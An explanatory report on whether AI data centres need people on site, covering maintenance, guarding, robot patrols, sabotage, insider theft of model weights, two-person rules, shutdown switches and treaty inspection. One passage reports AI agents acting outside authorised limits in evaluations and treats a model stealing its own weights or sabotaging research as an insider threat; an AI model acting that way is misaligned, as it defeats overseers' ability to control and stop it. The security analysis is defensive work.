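A solar-and-battery site needs no fuel, so its own crew does nearly all the work. A desert data centre that uses 100 megawatts around the clock would need 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. In midwinter, panels that turn to follow the sun might average 17% of their rated output, so 700 megawatts of panels would produce 700 × 0.17 × 24, or 2,856 megawatt-hours a day. If the batteries lost 8% of that, about 2,630 would remain, slightly more than the data centre needs. Batteries that hold 2,400 megawatt-hours would cover a full day without sun, but the site would need another source during longer cloudy spells.

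The site would have nearly 1.2 million panels of 600 watts each, 175 inverters of four megawatts and 480 battery containers of five megawatt-hours. At 2.5 hectares per megawatt, the panels would cover 17.5 square kilometres (about seven square miles). The table shows the estimated yearly maintenance.

| Task | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Servicing inverters | Two people for a day each | 2,800 |
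| Checking battery containers | Two people for half a day each | 3,840 |
| Mowing | Three times a year, two hectares an hour | 2,625 |
| Washing panels | Twice a year, one megawatt an hour | 1,400 |
| Repairing inverters | A quarter fail each year, 16 hours each | 700 |
| Replacing panels | One in 1,000 a year, one hour each | 1,170 |
| Total | | 12,535 |

At 1,760 hours each, that is about seven full-time workers. Repairs to cables, switches and the motors that turn the panels could raise the number to ten. Someone also has to watch the controls, but one remote team can do this for many sites. Ten workers would add 0.1 workers per megawatt to the data centre's staffing, compared with the 0.25 to 1 estimated earlier for a gigawatt campus. Mowing and washing make up about a third of the hours and are the easiest tasks to automate. Some solar farms already use robots for both.

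If the crew left, inverter failures would probably be the main limit on the site's power. With a quarter of the inverters failing each year, the site couldn't meet a midwinter day's demand after four or five months. The panels average about 25% of their rated output over a whole year, so on a typical day the site could still meet full demand for almost two years. After four years, 37% of the inverters would still work and could supply about 59 megawatts on average. These estimates are optimistic because they ignore dust and failed batteries, but they support the claim that solar could last for years, provided the data centre can run on less and less power. However, the data centre's own pumps and cooling plant would probably have failed before the four years were up.

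## Can machines guard the site?

Guarding an AI data centre means detecting an intruder, assessing whether the alarm is real, delaying the intruder, and responding in person. Sensors already do most of the detecting, and fences, walls and locks do most of the delaying. Software is taking over more of the assessment. Response is the hardest part to automate, and whether a site needs its own people for it depends largely on how long the barriers can delay an intruder.

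### The race against the barriers

Engineers who protect nuclear sites and military bases use a simple test. Guards can stop an intruder only if

assessment time + response time < delay remaining after detection

The delay includes the time the intruder needs to do the damage or take something. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), training slides from a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treats assessment as part of detection and counts barriers only once something has detected the intruder. A wall that takes an hour to cut through is little use if no alarm goes off and the intruder has all night. An older US military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, recommends a total delay equal to the guards' response time, which leaves no margin if a guard goes to the wrong door.

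*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, gives sample times for an intruder to get through a site. Climbing a fence takes 8 to 10 seconds, breaking through an outer door, window or wall takes one to two minutes, and breaking through a hardened inner door takes two to four. The intruder then works inside for three minutes. The guide's total of 8 minutes 39 seconds also includes time to cross open ground at 10 feet a second, which implies a distance of about 600 feet (180 metres).

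Suppose an AI data centre had these barriers, and someone took one minute to check an alarm. If a guard on site then took four minutes to arrive and the police took 15, the guard would get there five minutes after the alarm and the police 16 minutes after it.

| Where a sensor first detects the intruder | Delay left | Guard on site | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the fence | 8.5 minutes | 3.5 minutes to spare | 7.5 minutes late |
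| Outer door, once open | 6 minutes | 1 minute to spare | 10 minutes late |
| Inner door, once open | 3 minutes | 2 minutes late | 13 minutes late |

Moving the first sensor from the inner door to the fence lets a guard on site reach an intruder in time, but police called from elsewhere would still be too late. Even if the alarm were assessed instantly, they would arrive 6.5 minutes late. The owner could make up the time with stronger doors and walls, or by detecting people well outside the fence. A person walks about 630 metres in 7.5 minutes, but someone that far away may just be walking a dog, and the police won't respond to that.

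A guard who reaches an intruder must also be able to stop them. If a guard arrives in time 90% of the time, and can then stop the intruder half the time, the guard succeeds only 45% of the time. Nobody knows how often most human guards could stop an intruder they reached. According to the speaker's notes to Sandia's slides, private guards have never been tested in an attack, so their "effectiveness under fire" is unknown.

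Off-site responders can protect a site if its barriers are strong enough. *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Physical Protection System Analysis* (2022) modelled small nuclear plants that rely on such responders. The defence succeeded 78% of the time against sequential attacks by six or fewer attackers. A data centre's owner might accept a similar failure rate, because a successful attack there wouldn't release radiation.

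But dry coolers and transformers usually stand outdoors, where the strongest barriers don't protect them. An intruder who climbs the fence, runs 100 feet and spends a minute damaging a cooler needs about 80 seconds, which is too little time for the guard in the example to intervene. Walls around this equipment would help if they let enough air through.

### What machines do now

A camera with automated alerts checks what it records against a rule, such as no people near the fence after dark, but wind, animals and headlights can also trigger an alert. If a campus had 500 cameras and each raised one false alert a day, checking the alerts at two minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Software that correctly discarded 95% of them would cut this to 50 minutes, so one person could monitor many sites remotely. The software might also discard a rare alert caused by a real intruder, so operators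 need overlapping sensors and regular tests in which someone climbs the fence.

Drones can make that check faster. At 15 metres a second, a drone would reach a fence a kilometre away in just over a minute, well before a guard on foot. Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) lists security patrols among their uses. A drone can show an operator what set off an alarm and follow an intruder, but it can't detain anyone.

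Legged robots can patrol at ground level. Boston Dynamics sells the four-legged Spot for $175,000 to $300,000. It climbs stairs, follows set routes and carries sensors for heat, leaks and unusual noises. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 starts at $165,000 and streams video to security staff. Jacobs writes in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities* that, according to Ghost Robotics, a "handful" of data centres use the Vision 60, mainly around the perimeter.

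The best-documented user is Novva Data Centers, which has a team of Spot robots at its 1.5-million-square-foot site in West Jordan, Utah. They collect environmental data, check equipment and alert staff to anything unusual, such as an overheating power unit. This work is closer to a facilities engineer's rounds than a guard's, and may be the better use of the robots, since equipment probably overheats more often than someone tries to break in.

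Neither maker claims that its robots can replace human guards. Michael Subhan, Ghost Robotics' chief growth officer, says the company wants to "augment the guard". People still watch the video from both companies' robots and decide how to respond. In the timing example, a robot already near the alarm might cut assessment from a minute to ten seconds. It could also shine a light and relay an operator's voice, which might deter a curious teenager, but a determined intruder could walk round it.

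### Is a robot cheaper than a guard?

Jacobs compares the robots' prices with the cost of one human guard, about $150,000 a year including benefits and shifts. It isn't clear whether that figure covers one employee or one guard post.

ZipRecruiter's *Security Guard Data Center* (2026) puts average pay for the job at $39,591 a year. If benefits, payroll taxes and supervision add 30%, each guard costs about $51,000. Staffing a post day and night takes about five guards, which costs about $257,000 a year. The $150,000 figure is therefore nearly three times the cost of an average guard, but only a little more than half the cost of a post. Some data centres pay far above the average, so the figure could be right for one armed guard in an expensive city, but it would then not be typical of the rest of the industry.

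The robot's price leaves out costs too. Suppose that a continuous patrol needs two robots because they have to recharge, and that each lasts four years and costs 15% of its purchase price a year to maintain. Suppose also that one remote operator watches ten patrols, and that the operator's post costs as much as a guard's. None of these assumptions comes from the makers, and actual contracts could differ a lot.

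| Yearly cost of one continuous patrol | Spot at $240,000 | Vision 60 at $165,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots, spread over four years | $120,000 | $82,500 |
| Upkeep | $72,000 | $49,500 |
| A tenth of the remote operator's post | $26,000 | $26,000 |
| Total | $218,000 | $158,000 |
| One guard post | $257,000 | $257,000 |

On these assumptions, robots save money, but the saving depends on how many patrols each operator watches. If each operator watched only one, a Spot patrol would cost $449,000, far more than the guard. Spot breaks even at about four patrols per operator, and the cheaper Vision 60 at just over two. Few campuses would need ten continuous patrols, so an operator watching that many would probably have to cover several sites, which would be a problem if two alarms went off at once.

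Boston Dynamics says most customers recover Spot's cost within 18 months, according to Jacobs. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*, gives the company's estimate as within two years. Dividing the middle of Spot's price range by $150,000 gives 19 months, so a calculation that ignores the operator and upkeep roughly matches the company's claim. The company may have calculated it differently, for instance by counting outages that inspections prevented. With the costs in the table, two Spots would pay for themselves in about three years.

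All this assumes that the robots replace a guard. If they only assist one, as Subhan says, the owner pays for both and gets better coverage instead of a saving.

Suppose a campus has six guard posts: two gates, a reception desk, a camera room and two patrols. Staffing them takes about 30 employees, or five per post. If robots took over the patrols and a remote centre monitored the cameras, 15 employees would remain. Badge readers, automatic gates and an intercom could replace most of those, but then nobody on site could respond to an intruder. The campus would need either one post for a responder or enough extra barriers to delay intruders until the police arrived. A wall that adds 7.5 minutes of delay might be cheaper than spending $257,000 a year for decades to staff the post, at least for a new building.

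### What the law leaves to people

A remote guard can question a visitor over an intercom and check the answer with the person the visitor claims to be meeting. Calming a protest remotely is harder. A crowd may respond to someone who listens and knows when to step back, but a four-legged robot with a loudspeaker could easily make people angrier. Guards may have to calm protests more often. In a March 2026 Gallup survey, seven in ten US adults opposed building AI data centres near them.

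Detaining someone or using force is a different problem, because the law gives these powers to people. Virginia, which has the densest cluster of data centres in the world, lets a registered armed security officer make an arrest for an offence committed in the officer's presence at a site the officer's company is contracted to protect. An unarmed guard has roughly the same powers as any private citizen. Guards may use reasonable force to remove a trespasser who refuses to leave, but not deadly force merely to protect property.

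In England and Wales, anyone may arrest a person who is committing an indictable offence (one serious enough for a jury trial), such as burglary. The arrest must be necessary, for example to prevent damage or escape, and it must be impractical to wait for the police. Ordinary trespass is usually a civil matter, so a guard can remove the trespasser but not arrest them. Any force must be reasonable. Contract guards need individual licences, and in practice they don't carry guns.

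A robot can't be the arresting officer in Virginia or hold a guard's licence in England. Its operator might have the legal power to make an arrest but wouldn't be at the scene to do it. A pair of interlocking doors could trap an intruder automatically, but the owner could be liable for false imprisonment if the doors trapped the wrong person, and fire rules generally require that people can get out.

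Little of the law on armed robots is settled. US federal law bans flying a drone that carries a dangerous weapon without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration. The closest precedents for ground robots concern spring guns, which fire when a trespasser touches a wire. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun that wounded a thief. In the nineteenth century, England made it a crime to set such traps, except to protect a home at night.

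A robot that shot trespassers by itself would look much like a spring gun, which fires when someone trips a wire. Its owner could argue that the robot, unlike a wire, can tell a burglar from a firefighter, but that argument is largely untested. A remote operator who pulled the trigger would be in a stronger legal position if someone's life were in danger. But because the operator isn't in danger, they couldn't claim self-defence, a common justification for a guard who shoots, and would have to be defending someone else.

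Manufacturers disagree about whether to arm robots. In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics did not sign, and a year earlier one of its partners had exhibited a Ghost robot armed with a rifle.

Someone also has to answer for what happened. A guard can testify about an intruder they saw, and can face charges for using too much force. Video is often better evidence than a guard's memory. Somebody usually has to tell the court where the video came from and that nobody has altered it, but that person doesn't have to work at the site. Physically detaining someone and using force are the tasks here that most clearly require a person on site.

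### Trespassers and saboteurs

The force a site might need depends on who attacks it. A trespasser enters without permission, perhaps to steal copper or take photographs. A saboteur wants to damage the site and may have planned how to beat the response. In a military attack, a state uses weapons that no private guard force can stop.

Break-ins and tampering are the everyday physical risk. In *Dateline Ashburn*, Marx (2025) calls them persistent at the Virginia cluster and says the immediate dangers there are far less dramatic than the attacks that make headlines. Cameras, locks and one guard are a reasonable defence against most such incidents, since a trespasser who hears a voice or sees a light has little reason to stay.

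Sabotage is less common but can be over before anyone responds. Extinction Rebellion activists in Amsterdam threw dozens of balloons over the fence of a construction site for a 78-megawatt data centre. The balloons held hydrogen peroxide, acetic acid, salt and acrylic paint, which the group hoped would eat into the concrete and rust its steel, according to 24 Kanal's *Напад на центр обробки даних Microsoft*. The builder, Pure Data Centres Group, said the foundations were undamaged and work was on schedule. The activists didn't have to cross the fence, so a guard could at best have identified them or caught them as they left.

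Some of the violence happens away from the sites, where a guard at the data centre can't prevent it. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that someone in Indianapolis shot at the home of an official who had backed a local data centre.

The most serious known plot against a US data centre in recent years was also stopped far from the site. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who allegedly planned to bomb an Amazon Web Services (AWS) site in Virginia. Someone had reported his posts on a militia forum, and an undercover officer then sold him fake explosives, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Man Arrested After Failed AWS Bomb Plot*. Four minutes is far too slow against a truck bomb, so detection has to come days or weeks earlier. Software could search for such threats, but in this case an informant and an undercover officer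 had to gain the man's trust.

### Drones and missiles

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones directly hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third site in Bahrain. AWS confirmed the damage at all three (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon, and cites Uptime Institute's description of the strikes as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. Two of the three zones (clusters of one or more data centres) in AWS's UAE region went offline. The strikes also set off fire-suppression systems, and the water caused some of the damage, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

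AWS lost a second Bahrain zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable, and by September had given up restoring access there and in one of the UAE zones, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers permanently lost data in both countries. Cruise missiles also hit the Bahrain site months after the first strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Most customers limited their losses by moving to other regions or restoring from backups.

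Russia and Ukraine have made similar attacks on each other's data centres. A Russian strike on 23 September 2026 destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the hosting company MiroHost. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation. Ukraine later struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

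Guards have too little time to stop a drone. One flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in 40 seconds, and fences don't slow it down. Even a guard who confirmed the threat at once could legally do little. Aviation law usually forbids private companies from jamming or shooting down drones without official permission, and some newer drones can't be jammed because they use no radio control signal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). Owners can put screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets to obstruct surveillance from the air. Officials in the UAE have suggested building data centres underground.

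MiroHost's experience suggests that backups elsewhere protect customers better than any safeguard at the site. The company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, so losing the building affected only about one customer in 20. Backups work less well for an AI company. It can copy its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but few companies could keep a spare gigawatt of chips idle.

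War also gives owners a reason to keep people away. MiroHost's employees were in a shelter elsewhere when the strike came. A crew living on site would have been in danger and couldn't have prevented the damage, though owners need people afterwards to fight fires and make repairs.

Most AI campuses are far from any front line. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* argues that sites inside the United States or China have some protection from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. But if much of the economy came to depend on a few dozen giant campuses, defence planners would have to consider how to protect them. The campuses would depend on any soldiers and air-defence crews this required, even though staffing ratios wouldn't include them.

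### Employers still want guards

US job postings that mention both "physical security" and "data centers" nearly quadrupled between early 2020 and mid-2026, or grew roughly 25% a year, according to Indeed figures in *Demand for Physical Security Workers at Data Centers Is Growing* (2026), which appears to have originated with Business Insider in June. Postings don't measure how many guards work at data centres, because one guard's job can produce several postings if people keep leaving, and many of the postings are for other work. A job at the cloud company CoreWeave evaluating sites and setting security standards pays $143,000 to $191,000. An Amazon job in Oregon managing security contractors and training workers pays about $50,000 to $87,000. Both pay well above the average for a data-centre guard.

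Security work is growing more slowly overall. IBISWorld (2026) counts about 992,000 people in US security services, a number that has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that security guards appeared for the first time in LinkedIn's 2025 list of fast-growing jobs, but that list covers every industry.

Part of the demand for guards at data centres comes from construction and should fade as each site is finished. Locksmith Ledger's *Growing Opportunities in Data Center Security* describes campuses where half the buildings are running while 5,000 to 7,000 workers build the rest. Guards have to keep the two halves separate, and access badges sometimes still work after their holders have left the project. Software could cancel those badges automatically, but checking thousands of new people, vehicles and toolboxes is harder to automate, and the article reports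 that there aren't always enough guards to do it.

People who sell guards' services naturally expect the demand to last. *Why people remain essential to data center security*, by the head of the data-centre group at the guard company Securitas, argues for combining technology with trained officers on site. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits security staff, says the growth is "not a blip" but that the jobs are not for a "security generalist". Her second point fits the pay figures. Employers seem to want more people who can run cameras, drones and access systems, and hiring them could let each site manage with fewer people on patrol.

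## Do people on site make the facility more secure or less?

Every guard, technician and contractor with a badge can get past the fence, and any of them could be an insider, meaning a person with authorised access who steals, sabotages or helps an attacker. Owners can reduce this risk by letting fewer people in. But that doesn't necessarily make the facility safer, because people also notice things that software misses and can act when an attacker has taken over the software.

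### What an insider could do

Model weights are probably the most valuable thing in the building. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fits on a two-terabyte drive smaller than a phone. The weights are harder to copy than to carry out. Copying them takes 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but 23 days if the hardware limits output to one megabyte a second. Encryption also helps, because a stolen drive is useless without the key. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise weights or pass them on by word of mouth.

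The techniques for building a model are harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of them can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Removing staff from the computer halls would do little to prevent such leaks, since the people who know these techniques mostly work in offices.

A technician could also plant a device. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gives the example of a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. In a colocation data centre, where several companies rent space, the person who plants it might work for another tenant. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that short-term contractors swap servers so often that one could install an altered part. They worry most about American and Chinese companies renting space in the same building. They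 don't cite a case of such tampering, although a successful one might never be discovered.

Attackers can pressure an honest employee into helping them. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an attacker's own candidate hired. Robots have no debts or families that an attacker could exploit, but the people who write their software and repair them do.

### RAND's five security levels

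Much of the later work uses the five security levels set out in RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to resist and includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main physical and staff measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Guards, entry only with authorisation, a log of visitors |
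| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Guards or locks at all times, searches for intruders and hidden devices, a programme to detect insiders |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | More guarding, a log of all access, no personal devices near the equipment, occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Still more guarding, supervision of everyone who enters, routine inspection of devices |

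The table doesn't include insiders until SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The higher levels call for more people guarding the computers and tighter limits on who can reach them.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Most of this access is through software, so removing technicians from a data hall wouldn't settle the disagreement.

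### Two ways to keep out a state

In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Work published in 2026 takes two different approaches to it.

The first is to control who enters. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for companies that develop and train frontier models. In secure areas, anyone without the highest of five clearance levels, including suppliers' engineers, would need a continuous escort, and at least two people with that clearance would have to be present at all times. Each entrance would have two interlocking doors to stop anyone following an authorised person in. Where sensitive material is in the open, someone would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes, which probably means guards on site.

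The company would screen its most trusted staff again every 13 months, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and say governments may have to help. They would also limit how fast data can leave the areas that hold the weights, so large transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives. Someone would have to handle those drives, so the limit would create a new sensitive job.

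The other approach is to remove the reasons for anyone to enter. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, start with the steps a data centre must perform and cut everything else. Their choices include fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and "minimal on-site presence". They also accept delays and interruptions, which makes low staffing easier to achieve because a broken server can wait for a supervised visit or be left unrepaired.

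RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a similar site, with restricted physical access and one-way data links, to run finished models rather than train new ones. RAND now says companies can build such sites with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions rule out many ordinary uses. A company training new models would find this approach harder, since it keeps changing its software and hardware.

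Official guidance doesn't yet settle how many people a site should admit. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, its power and cooling controls, and its staff to a related project. A workshop agenda from NIST (2026) lists presentations on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres, so owners may eventually have several standards to choose from.

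### How much safer is a pair?

A two-person rule bars anyone from entering a sensitive area or performing a sensitive act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100 staff would cooperate with an attacker. If two people decide independently, the chance that both would cooperate is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Colleagues' decisions to cooperate with an attacker aren't independent. The chance that a pair fails is the chance that one person cooperates, multiplied by the chance that the other does too once the first has agreed. Suppose each person alone would cooperate 1 time in 100. If the first can recruit a friend who would say yes 10% of the time, the pair fails 1 time in 1,000. If an attacker threatens both and the second gives in half the time once the first has, the pair fails 1 time in 200. If one of them already works for the attacker, the pair fails 1 time in 100, because only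 the other still has to agree.

Shared pressure raises the risk that both members of a pair will cooperate, even if they never discuss it. Suppose layoffs push the share who would cooperate to 5.5% at one site in ten, while it is 0.5% at the others. The average is still 1%, but both members of a pair would now cooperate about 1 time in 3,100.

Attackers would also choose whom to approach. An attacker who asked staff at random would need about 100 attempts on average to find someone who agreed. If each person who refused had a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the attacker would almost certainly be caught first. A bribe is much more likely to work on someone with heavy debts.

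The 1 in 10,000 applies to one pair, but an attacker can look for any two willing people among everyone with access. If each person independently has a 1% chance of being willing, the risk grows quickly with the number of people:

| People with access | Chance that at least one would cooperate | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 15 | 14% | 1% |
| 30 | 26% | 4% |
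| 100 | 63% | 26% |

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs might need 15 technicians if they worked alone, and 30 if a rule required them to work in pairs. Without the rule, there is a 14% chance that the staff include someone willing to help an attacker. With it, the attacker needs two such people, and there is a 4% chance that the staff include two. By this measure, the rule makes the site about four times safer. The attacker would still have to find both people and get them into the hall together.

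Changing partners at random makes that harder, but not for long. Thirty people can form 435 pairs, but even with only one pair on each of three daily shifts, any two people would have a 92% chance of working together within a year. Rotation is still useful because it gives partners less time to become friends. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on recommends considering it.

The second person must also understand the work. A guard watching a technician might notice them taking out a phone, but probably wouldn't recognise an altered network card. At $150,000 each, 15 extra technicians would cost $2.25 million a year, very little for a cluster with over $4 billion of computing hardware. The bigger drawback is that the rule gives more people access. Robots that handled routine repairs would help by reducing the number of visits.

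### When one system runs everything

An unstaffed site needs software to run its doors, cameras, robots and power. If one system ran them all, an attacker who took it over could unlock a door, replay old camera footage and send a robot to pull out a drive, without having to bribe anyone.

Separate systems reduce this risk in the same way as a two-person rule. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of breaking into each of two independent systems, the chance of breaking into both is 1 in 10,000. The chance is higher if the systems share a password or software supplier, just as it is if the two people in a two-person rule are friends. Kroll's *Data Center Security* (2026) says cameras, badge readers and alarms are becoming more connected but more fragile, and that a badge-system outage can cause safety and computing problems at once. Kroll sells security advice, so it benefits from such warnings,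 but the reasoning is sound.

A person with a manual switch fails for different reasons than software does. They may be asleep, frightened or corrupt, but a hacker can't change what they do by breaking into the site's software. If an attacker has a 1 in 100 chance of controlling a system, and the person on duty would notice and stop the attack nine times out of ten, the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

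A person on site can catch false camera images only if they have another way to see what is happening. An engineer who relies on the same cameras as the software will see the same false images, so they need to be able to walk into the room or read a gauge that isn't connected to the network.

The switch must also work independently of the power-management software, either mechanically or through its own wiring. An on-screen button that sends a request to that software would fail along with it. To stop the computers, the switch must cut the power between the batteries and the racks, because disconnecting the site from the grid would normally just start the backup generators.

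*AI Security and Frontier Hazards* (MINT Research, 2026) reports that AI agents acted outside their authorised limits in 2026, including in three real-world incidents during cybersecurity evaluations by the AI company Anthropic. This is a good reason not to give an AI agent control of the only switch that could stop it. The failures involved internet access and monitoring, so they don't show that an agent could get past a locked door or a manual breaker. Thiergart and colleagues count an AI model that tries to steal its own weights or sabotage research as a form of insider threat, but their draft has no measures designed specifically for it.

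### What outside inspectors would check

If countries agreed to limit AI development, each would want to know that the others were complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous checks on how declared sites use their AI chips, using methods including on-site inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If the checks weren't good enough, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that they stayed off.

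An inspector would probably count the chips, compare them with the owner's declaration, and check the seals on the racks. The inspector would also look for signs that someone had bypassed a sensor or moved a camera. Machines could take over much of the routine watching. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, and considers this feasible within two years. Inspectors could also install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to make sure nobody adds, removes or modifies any. Nuclear inspectors already rely on more than 23,000 seals to show whether anyone has interfered with material or equipment.

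Even a 1% error in a power meter could hide 10 megawatts at a gigawatt site, enough for about 83 racks of 72 GPUs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues think cheats could probably get round all three until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but they depend on staff who know what is going on. An unstaffed hall would have no technicians to interview, although the engineers who control it remotely could still talk.

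Inspectors wouldn't have to check every rack. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests they could visit randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. A gigawatt site has about 8,300 racks. If the owner had tampered with 83, checking 300 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 20 minutes a rack, five inspectors could do this in less than three days. If the owner had tampered with only ten, inspectors would have to check about 2,150 for the same chance.

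Remote monitoring could therefore replace most of the time inspectors spend on site, but they would probably still need to visit. Someone has to install the cameras and confirm that they show the real room. A robot could photograph the seals, but if it belonged to the facility's owner, the inspectors would be trusting the party they are supposed to check.

Inspectors are also a security risk, since one of them could be a spy. Soviet objections to on-site inspection delayed arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and intelligence instead. Staff at an AI data centre could escort inspectors and keep them away from screens, but a suspicious government might still refuse to let them in.

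The draft treaty notes that US meat plants can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is on site. A similar rule for AI would require a person at the data centre, however good its robots were.

### Who should enter, switch off and keep watch

The case for fewer people is strongest in the computer halls. Most repairs there can wait for two authorised technicians, and every person with access adds to the risk. Owners who can leave broken servers in place, or have robots replace them, should be able to keep the halls empty most of the time.

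The rooms that hold the power and cooling equipment contain no model weights, and an engineer may have only minutes to get in and fix a failed generator. Sabotage is still a danger. Chamberlin (2025), in *Why Physical Security Gaps Are a Threat to AI*, says owners often leave these rooms poorly secured, even though one tripped power unit can stop whole racks. The engineers who work there don't need a key to the computer halls, so a site could keep its emergency staff without letting them near the weights.

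Deciding who can shut the facility down is harder, because the same switch can be used to stop an attack or carry one out. Suppose each of two people would use it correctly in an emergency 95% of the time and has a 1% chance of being willing to misuse it. If either can act alone, at least one will respond correctly 99.75% of the time, but there is about a 2% chance that at least one would misuse the switch. If both must agree, the risk of misuse falls to 1 in 10,000 at best, but they will respond correctly only about 90% of the time. NIST's guidance warns about this problem with requiring two people to agree when public safety depends on an immediate response.

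A training site should probably let one person stop the computers but require two to agree to restart them. Each hour of a mistaken shutdown at a gigawatt site would waste about $730,000 of the computing hardware's working life, but the job could resume from a checkpoint, whereas nobody can take back stolen weights. If hospitals or emergency services depend on the site, a mistaken shutdown could kill people, so it would be safer to give each hall its own switch and keep a backup site running.

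Someone also has to check the people in charge of security. In the SL5 draft, the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager would certify that the site meets the physical requirements. That person knows the building best but may be under pressure to open it on time, so an outside body should have the final say. RAND's 2024 report recommends that outside teams test a site's defences, including against insiders, from SL3 upwards. Managers also need to share warning signs with each other. Kroll says insider programmes usually fail because these signs stay scattered across departments, where one might know about odd badge use and another about a dispute with a manager.

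A guard who can delete camera footage can hide a colleague's crime, so the recordings should go to a team elsewhere that has no keys to the building. But that team works for the same owner as the guards, so to catch an owner who breaks the rules, an inspector would need a separate copy that the owner can't alter.

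## When could AI facilities and their suppliers do without people altogether?

A data centre could run for a month with nobody inside and still depend on people around the world. Spare machines, stored fuel and software could keep it running for that month, but none of these makes new chips. At the 9% annual failure rate used earlier, half of the chips would fail within eight years. For the data centre to last without people, machines would also have to make the replacement chips, the robots that install them and the power plants that supply their electricity.

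A single building can already run without workers. The Japanese robot maker FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 where robots assemble other robots around the clock, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). But about 25 years later, people still help to produce the motors, bearings, steel and electricity that the factory needs.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test for the whole industry in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). By this test, AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems, together with their chips, factories, power plants and robots, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

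Better software might fit more copies of an AI onto existing chips. Once those gains ran out, Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, robots would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch the chips and build somewhere to run them. For AI to count as able to do without people, the machines that do this work must already be in place. It might not qualify if robots were able to maintain power plants but owners still employed people to do it.

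Cotra later defined three thresholds that any sector could cross on the way, also in Planned Obsolescence. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something without people, however little. At parity, losing the machines would hurt output more than losing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would raise output. In her main example, farming, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines but by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves. Only the first row of the table describes real farms, and the figures in the other rows are invented.

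| Stage | Harvest lost without people | Harvest lost without machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farming today | 100% | Over 90% |
| Adequacy | 99% | 95% |
| Parity | 85% | 95% |
| Supremacy | None, and the harvest grows | Nearly all |

Computers have already reached supremacy in chess. A person can still team up with a computer, but only by deferring to it on every move, and spending the same money entirely on computers would win more games.

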